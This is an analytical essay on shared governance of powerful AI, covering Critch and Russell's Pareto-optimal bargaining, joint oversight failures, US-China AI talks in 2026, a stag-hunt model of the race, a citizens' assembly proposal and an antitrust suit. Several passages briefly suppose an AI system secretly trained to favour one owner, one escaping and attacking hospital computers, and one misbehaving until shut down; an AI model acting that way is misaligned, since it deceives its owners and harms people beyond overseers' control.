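Critch and Stuart Russell address the first of these problems in *Servant of Many Masters* (2017). They imagine two parties with different goals who want one agent, which could be a robot, a company or a powerful AI system, to act for both. The parties want its policy to be *Pareto-optimal*, which means that no other policy would be better for one party without being worse for the other.

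The economist John Harsanyi had already solved this problem for parties who share the same beliefs about what each policy would lead to. Let U₁ and U₂ measure how well an outcome serves each party. The agent should then maximise

w₁U₁ + w₂U₂

where the weights w₁ and w₂ are how much each party counts. The parties settle the weights at the start, and they never change.

Rivals rarely share beliefs, and Critch and Russell use an example about a cake to show that fixed weights fail when beliefs differ. Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake neither of them has seen. Each values half the cake at 20, the whole cake at 30 and no cake at 0. Neither cares what colour it is, but Alice is 90% sure it's red and Bob is 90% sure it's green.

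Suppose the robot gives Alice a fixed weight of r and Bob 1 − r. Giving Alice the whole cake scores 30r, giving it to Bob scores 30(1 − r), and splitting it scores 20. Ties aside, the robot gives Alice everything if r is above two-thirds, gives Bob everything if r is below one-third, and otherwise splits the cake. The colour doesn't affect its decision. But Alice and Bob would both rather bet on the colour, with the whole cake going to whoever guessed right.

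| Rule | Alice expects | Bob expects | What they actually get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice gets the cake | 30 | 0 | 30 and 0 |
| Bob gets the cake | 0 | 30 | 0 and 30 |
| They split it | 20 | 20 | 20 and 20 |
| Whoever guessed right gets it | 27 | 27 | 30 for one, 0 for the other |

Critch and Russell's main result is a rule for such cases. The robot should use each party's own beliefs to judge what would serve that party, and multiply each party's starting weight by the probability that party gave to what the robot has since observed. Influence therefore shifts towards the party whose predictions come true.

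If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the ratio of their weights becomes 9:1. Giving Alice the whole cake then scores 0.9 × 30 = 27, compared with 20 for splitting it. If Bob made a second wrong prediction of the same kind, the ratio would become 81:1. But if each had been only 60% sure, the robot would have split the cake, because 0.6 × 30 is only 18. When the parties have the same beliefs, the weights don't change and Harsanyi's formula holds.

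States that disagree about the risks of a shared AI system might still reach a deal if the system's behavior depends on how events turn out. Suppose one government thinks the system can safely run factories, and another expects it to cause accidents. They may never agree on a fixed compromise, but both might accept a system that takes more risks after safe years and fewer after accidents, because each expects to be proved right. Critch and Russell argue that if nations can't agree on a policy for a joint system, they may prefer to build separate ones and race. Critch says his main reason for the work is to prevent this.

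### After the bet

Alice and Bob can't both be right. Together they expect 54 from the bet, but it yields a total of 30 whatever the colour, less than the 40 from an even split. The apparent gain comes entirely from their disagreement, and one of them ends up with nothing.

Bob might then grab the cake. Critch and Russell acknowledge this problem with the proviso that the parties must still be willing to keep the contract after events have settled its bets. Between states, this is the commitment problem again, since no court can make the loser accept the result. The loser would also have less influence over everything the shared system dealt with, so a government that had been too optimistic about accidents could lose influence over trade as well.

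Smaller bets might last longer. Suppose three-quarters of a cake is worth 25 and a quarter is worth 10. If the loser keeps a quarter, each party expects 23.5, which is less than 27 but more than 20. A loser who could get 8 by breaking the deal would have no reason to do so. Similarly, two states could agree that each would always get at least what it could get by leaving, though that amount would change with their relative power.

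The result also assumes that each party knows what the other believes. If Bob is very keen to bet on green, Alice should wonder whether he has already looked in the box. Governments hide what their spies and laboratories have found, so each might suspect the other of offering only bets it knew it would win. Both would have to trust the agent, although somebody could have trained it to secretly favour one owner. Critch and Russell leave for later work the case where the owners keep some active control over the system, as governments surely would.

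### Theft, hidden projects and shared blame

A joint project gives more people a chance to steal the technology, as Klaus Fuchs did for the Soviet Union after he came to Los Alamos with the British team. The Soviets still had to build a reactor to make plutonium before they could build a bomb from the design he gave them. An AI model is a set of computer files, so a thief with enough chips could use it almost at once.

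The partners would also have to decide where to put the computers. If the computers are all in one country, its government can seize them. If each partner keeps a copy of the model, any of them can leave and continue alone, and the race starts again with better systems. The partners could encrypt the model so that it runs only when all of them supply a key, which would give each a veto. But a government with the chips in its territory might be able to bypass the encryption.

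Joint ownership also doesn't end a race if the partners keep private projects. Patell and Guest point out that nobody can yet reliably confirm that a country has no secret AI systems. A partner that cheated could take everything the joint project learned and add its own discoveries, so it might do better than in an open race.

Joint oversight of an AI system by different companies or governments, which Critch and Krueger call *collaborative governance*, can have serious failures even when the partners trust each other. Suppose one inspector working alone catches 90% of dangerous faults. Two inspectors who relax because the other is checking might catch 60% each, or 84% together if their mistakes were independent. If groupthink led them to miss the same faults, together they would catch only 60%.

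Shared control can also delay the response to an emergency. If a system starts to misbehave, an engineer who needs approval from three governments may act too late. Critch and Krueger suggest letting any partner shut the system down alone, which would avoid that delay. But if restarting it then required everyone's agreement, one partner could hold out for concessions.

Partners can also collude against everyone else. If the United States and China jointly controlled the world's most powerful AI, they would have less reason to fight each other, but the other 191 UN members would have good reason to fear them.

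### Projects that rivals have shared

In 2025 the research organisation Forethought suggested Intelsat as a model for an international AGI project. Intelsat, founded in 1964, built the first global network of communications satellites. The United States led it and at first held most of the votes, but other countries had a share in decisions, and that share later grew. A similar project might suit an American government that wanted its allies' money and goodwill without giving up its lead. The model is less promising for including a rival, because the Soviet Union stayed out of Intelsat and helped to found a competing organisation, Intersputnik, in 1971.

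Others have called for a "CERN for AI", after the European physics laboratory near Geneva. CERN publishes its results openly, which would be dangerous with some AI research, and it ended its cooperation with Russia in 2024 over the invasion of Ukraine.

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor in France, is a better precedent. China, Russia and the United States belong to it, along with the European Union, India, Japan and South Korea. Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev backed the idea in 1985, the members signed their agreement in 2006, and the reactor should start research in the 2030s. So rivals can share a large technical project for decades. But fusion hasn't yet given anyone a military or commercial advantage, and no member could easily have finished first on its own. An AI project that moved at ITER's pace would need some way to stop everyone else from overtaking it.

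### Talks between Washington and Beijing

Rivals give up less under mutual restraint than under joint ownership, because each keeps its own systems and only agrees to limits on them. MIRI's draft treaty is the most detailed recent proposal of this kind. Governments have agreed to much less. In November 2024, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither side gave up anything it wanted, and neither can check that the other complies.

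The Trump administration and the Chinese government agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to start new talks on AI safety. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials valued these talks for what they could reveal about China's progress and vulnerabilities. Because Chinese officials can also read this, they have a reason to disclose little.

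The U.S. and Chinese governments held a dialogue on AI in September, while Trump was publicly rejecting guardrails (Roytburg, 2026, *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails*). Trump and Xi then met in Washington for two days. Their summit produced no formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026, *Before the first AI crisis, Washington and Beijing need a habit of talking*). But the two countries agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications (ABC News, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel*).

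As of 17 November, the U.S. and China were due to hold more AI talks that month, but public statements still didn't explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

The channel could still prevent an accidental war. If a Chinese system escaped and attacked American hospital computers, a quick warning from Beijing might convince Washington that nobody had ordered the attack. The warning would be fairly believable, because governments don't like to admit such failures. But such warnings would not reassure a government that feared the other side's AI would work as planned.

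### The race as a stag hunt

Landemore and Tang (2026) propose a more ambitious plan in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*. Hélène Landemore is a political theorist at Yale University, and Audrey Tang is Taiwan's cyber ambassador and was its first minister of digital affairs. Their essay came out on 23 September, eleven days after Amodei called for slower progress and promised to give independent evaluators employee-level access to Anthropic's systems. Altman made the same promise within hours.

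Landemore and Tang argue that the AI race will go on even if the company heads sincerely want to slow down, because the race between companies is part of a larger one between the United States and China. American companies and officials defend the race between companies by saying that China will win if America slows down. Ending the race between the countries would take away that excuse.

In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by racing whatever the other does, so some outside power may have to force them to stop. Landemore and Tang think both AI races are more like a *stag hunt*, a game named after a story by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can catch a stag only if all of them keep to their posts. If one leaves to catch a hare, a small but certain meal, the stag escapes and the others go hungry. Every hunter prefers a share of the stag, but will take the hare if he doubts that the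 others will stay. For AI, the stag is progress slow enough to make the technology safe, and the hare is the lead that one company or country can gain by racing.

Some invented payoffs show how much depends on trust:

| Your choice | The other side slows down | The other side races |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | 10 | 0 |
| Race | 6 | 6 |

Slowing down is worth more than racing if you think the other side is more than 60% likely to slow down too. Trust becomes harder with more players. If a company needs five others to slow down, and each is independently 90% likely to do so, the chance that all five will is 59%, so the company races because this is below the 60% threshold.

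Landemore and Tang propose assurance rather than force as the way out. The hunters need to believe that the others are keeping to their posts, and ideally to see them doing it. This requires verification and a witness whom every side finds credible. The new evaluators could provide some verification by reporting whether a company was keeping to its pace. But the companies bring them in and set the risk thresholds they apply, so their reports can't reassure a competitor, let alone a rival government. Landemore and Tang therefore propose a global citizens' assembly as the witness. It would represent humanity's diversity and be independent of the AI companies and national governments.

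Their argument fails if the race is a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose that racing while the other side slows down is worth 12 instead of 6. Racing is then better whatever the other side does, so trust alone can't stop it. A 20% chance that racing ends in disaster would cut the 12 to 9.6, less than the 10 from slowing down together, and turn the game back into a stag hunt. But if a lone lead were worth 20, the chance of disaster would have to be over 50%. So whether the United States and China are in a stag hunt depends on how dangerous their leaders think AI is and how much they want to dominate. Trump talks about a contest with no second place and has rejected a slowdown, so he may not prefer slowing down together to a lone lead.

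Judging by Fudenberg and Koh's model of two firms, assurance could help at intermediate levels of danger, but it would be useless if both sides thought the danger was low.

### Would either government trust the witness?

Landemore had described how a global assembly might come about a month earlier. Landemore's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* sets out three stages:

1. AI companies use their chatbots to ask hundreds of millions of people what AI should and shouldn't do. This could produce a draft "constitution" for AI within months.
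2. People discuss the draft with each other online, with AI systems moderating.
3. Countries hold citizens' assemblies, and referendums where possible. A global assembly, which the UN would convene, then approves, changes or replaces the draft.

The result wouldn't be legally binding. Landemore compares it to the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which governments often violate but which has become more influential over time. Countries that refused to take part could lose access to joint safety research and favourable chip supplies. This would be a weak threat against the United States, whose companies design the best chips.

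Landemore admits that a chatbot consultation might not represent humanity, and that the models tend to understate the world's moral diversity. Poor representation would be especially bad for relations with China. Landemore names ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta AI as the platforms with enough reach, and none of them officially operates in mainland China, where about a sixth of humanity lives. Chinese chatbots could be used there, but the US government would probably doubt their summaries of what Chinese people wanted.

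The assembly would have a similar problem. If it had 1,000 members drawn in proportion to population, about 170 would come from China and about 40 from the United States. American officials would suspect that the Chinese members couldn't speak freely, since they would have to go home afterwards. The Trump administration has also said it rejects efforts by international bodies to control AI. A UN assembly that told American companies to slow down would probably confirm the administration's fears.

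The Chinese government is very unlikely to let an independent organisation recruit randomly selected citizens for a political assembly. It would also object if Taiwan took part as a country, and it may be suspicious of a proposal from a Taiwanese official. China has proposed its own World AI Cooperation Organization, so it does want international institutions for AI, but presumably ones where governments negotiate with each other. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) suggests that the United States and China were moving further apart on AI governance even as they met at more forums.

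A more basic problem with using citizens as witnesses is that a thousand randomly chosen people can't tell whether a data centre is secretly training a model. They would have to rely on inspectors, and a government that didn't trust the inspectors would have little reason to trust citizens who repeated their findings. During the Cold War, the American and Soviet governments checked arms agreements mainly with their own satellites and, later, their own inspectors. Rival governments would probably also want to examine the evidence about AI for themselves.

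An assembly could be more useful for deciding what to verify. Someone has to choose how much risk is acceptable, and inspectors have no special claim to make that choice. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* proposes that an assembly could set limits in advance for officials who have to act quickly in an emergency, and judge afterwards whether institutions acted legitimately. Neither job requires citizens to read computer logs. Past citizen deliberation gives some reason to think people would accept limits set this way, though nearly all of it took place within single countries.

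A global assembly might also influence governments that aren't racing. Patel and Wilson (2025), in *Could a Global Citizens’ Assembly Rebalance the Nationalist AI Arms Race?*, argue that it could bring missing public voices into the debate. Countries that control part of the chip supply, such as the Netherlands, could use its conclusions to justify pressuring the United States and China. This is a slower and less certain way to stop a race than convincing those two governments directly.

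Two days before the essay appeared, Tang said in a Japanese television interview that AI's actions must be verifiable but that safe uses, such as translation, should keep speeding up. SayIt's *2026-09-21 BS-TBS Hōdō 1930 Interview Summary* (2026) records Tang's suggestion that computing power meant for the least understood systems should go instead to areas known to be safe. That would make restraint less of a sacrifice but harder to verify, because inspectors would have to find out what each data centre was doing as well as how large it was.

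### Customers sue over the slowdown

American companies that want to slow down together also face antitrust law. On 18 September 2026, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. They say the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this would give subscribers less for their money. They want to represent paying customers across the country.

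Huamani (2026) reports in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* that the plaintiffs trace most of the coordination to 12 September. Amodei published his essay that day, and Altman, Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind responded in agreement. The plaintiffs also cite a July statement in which senior employees of several AI companies acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development.

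The plaintiffs object to a private agreement between companies. They don't object to a company slowing down by itself, or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. Their lead lawyer, Nick Rowley, warned that AI "could kill us all" if powerful companies control safety through self-serving deals. So these customers are making their own version of the complaint about exclusion, against an attempt to reduce the danger.

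The plaintiffs may have trouble proving that there was an agreement. Under American law, companies that say or do similar things haven't necessarily conspired, and Musk's whole reply to Amodei was "Dario is right," which he could write without promising anything. The plaintiffs would also have to show that the statements harmed them, which could be difficult if the companies kept releasing models as fast as before.

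A real agreement would face more risk under antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had stopped its members from bidding against each other on price. The society argued that cheap engineering would lead to unsafe buildings, but the Court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that agreed to slow down for safety might have to make a similar argument. Gan's common rule on computing power is the kind of agreement that could be ruled illegal.

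Amodei had anticipated the problem in his essay, where he asked the government to mediate between the companies or at least to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations." Altman replied that OpenAI didn't need to wait for an exemption or a new law to begin. Both could be right, because companies can share the results of safety tests without agreeing on how fast to build.

A law that limited every company would largely avoid the antitrust problem and let elected representatives, instead of the companies, set the limits. But Trump has rejected calls for regulation, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican who has often criticised the technology companies, said "there is no world" in which he would exempt them from antitrust law so they could collaborate. He feared they would collude and stifle competition.
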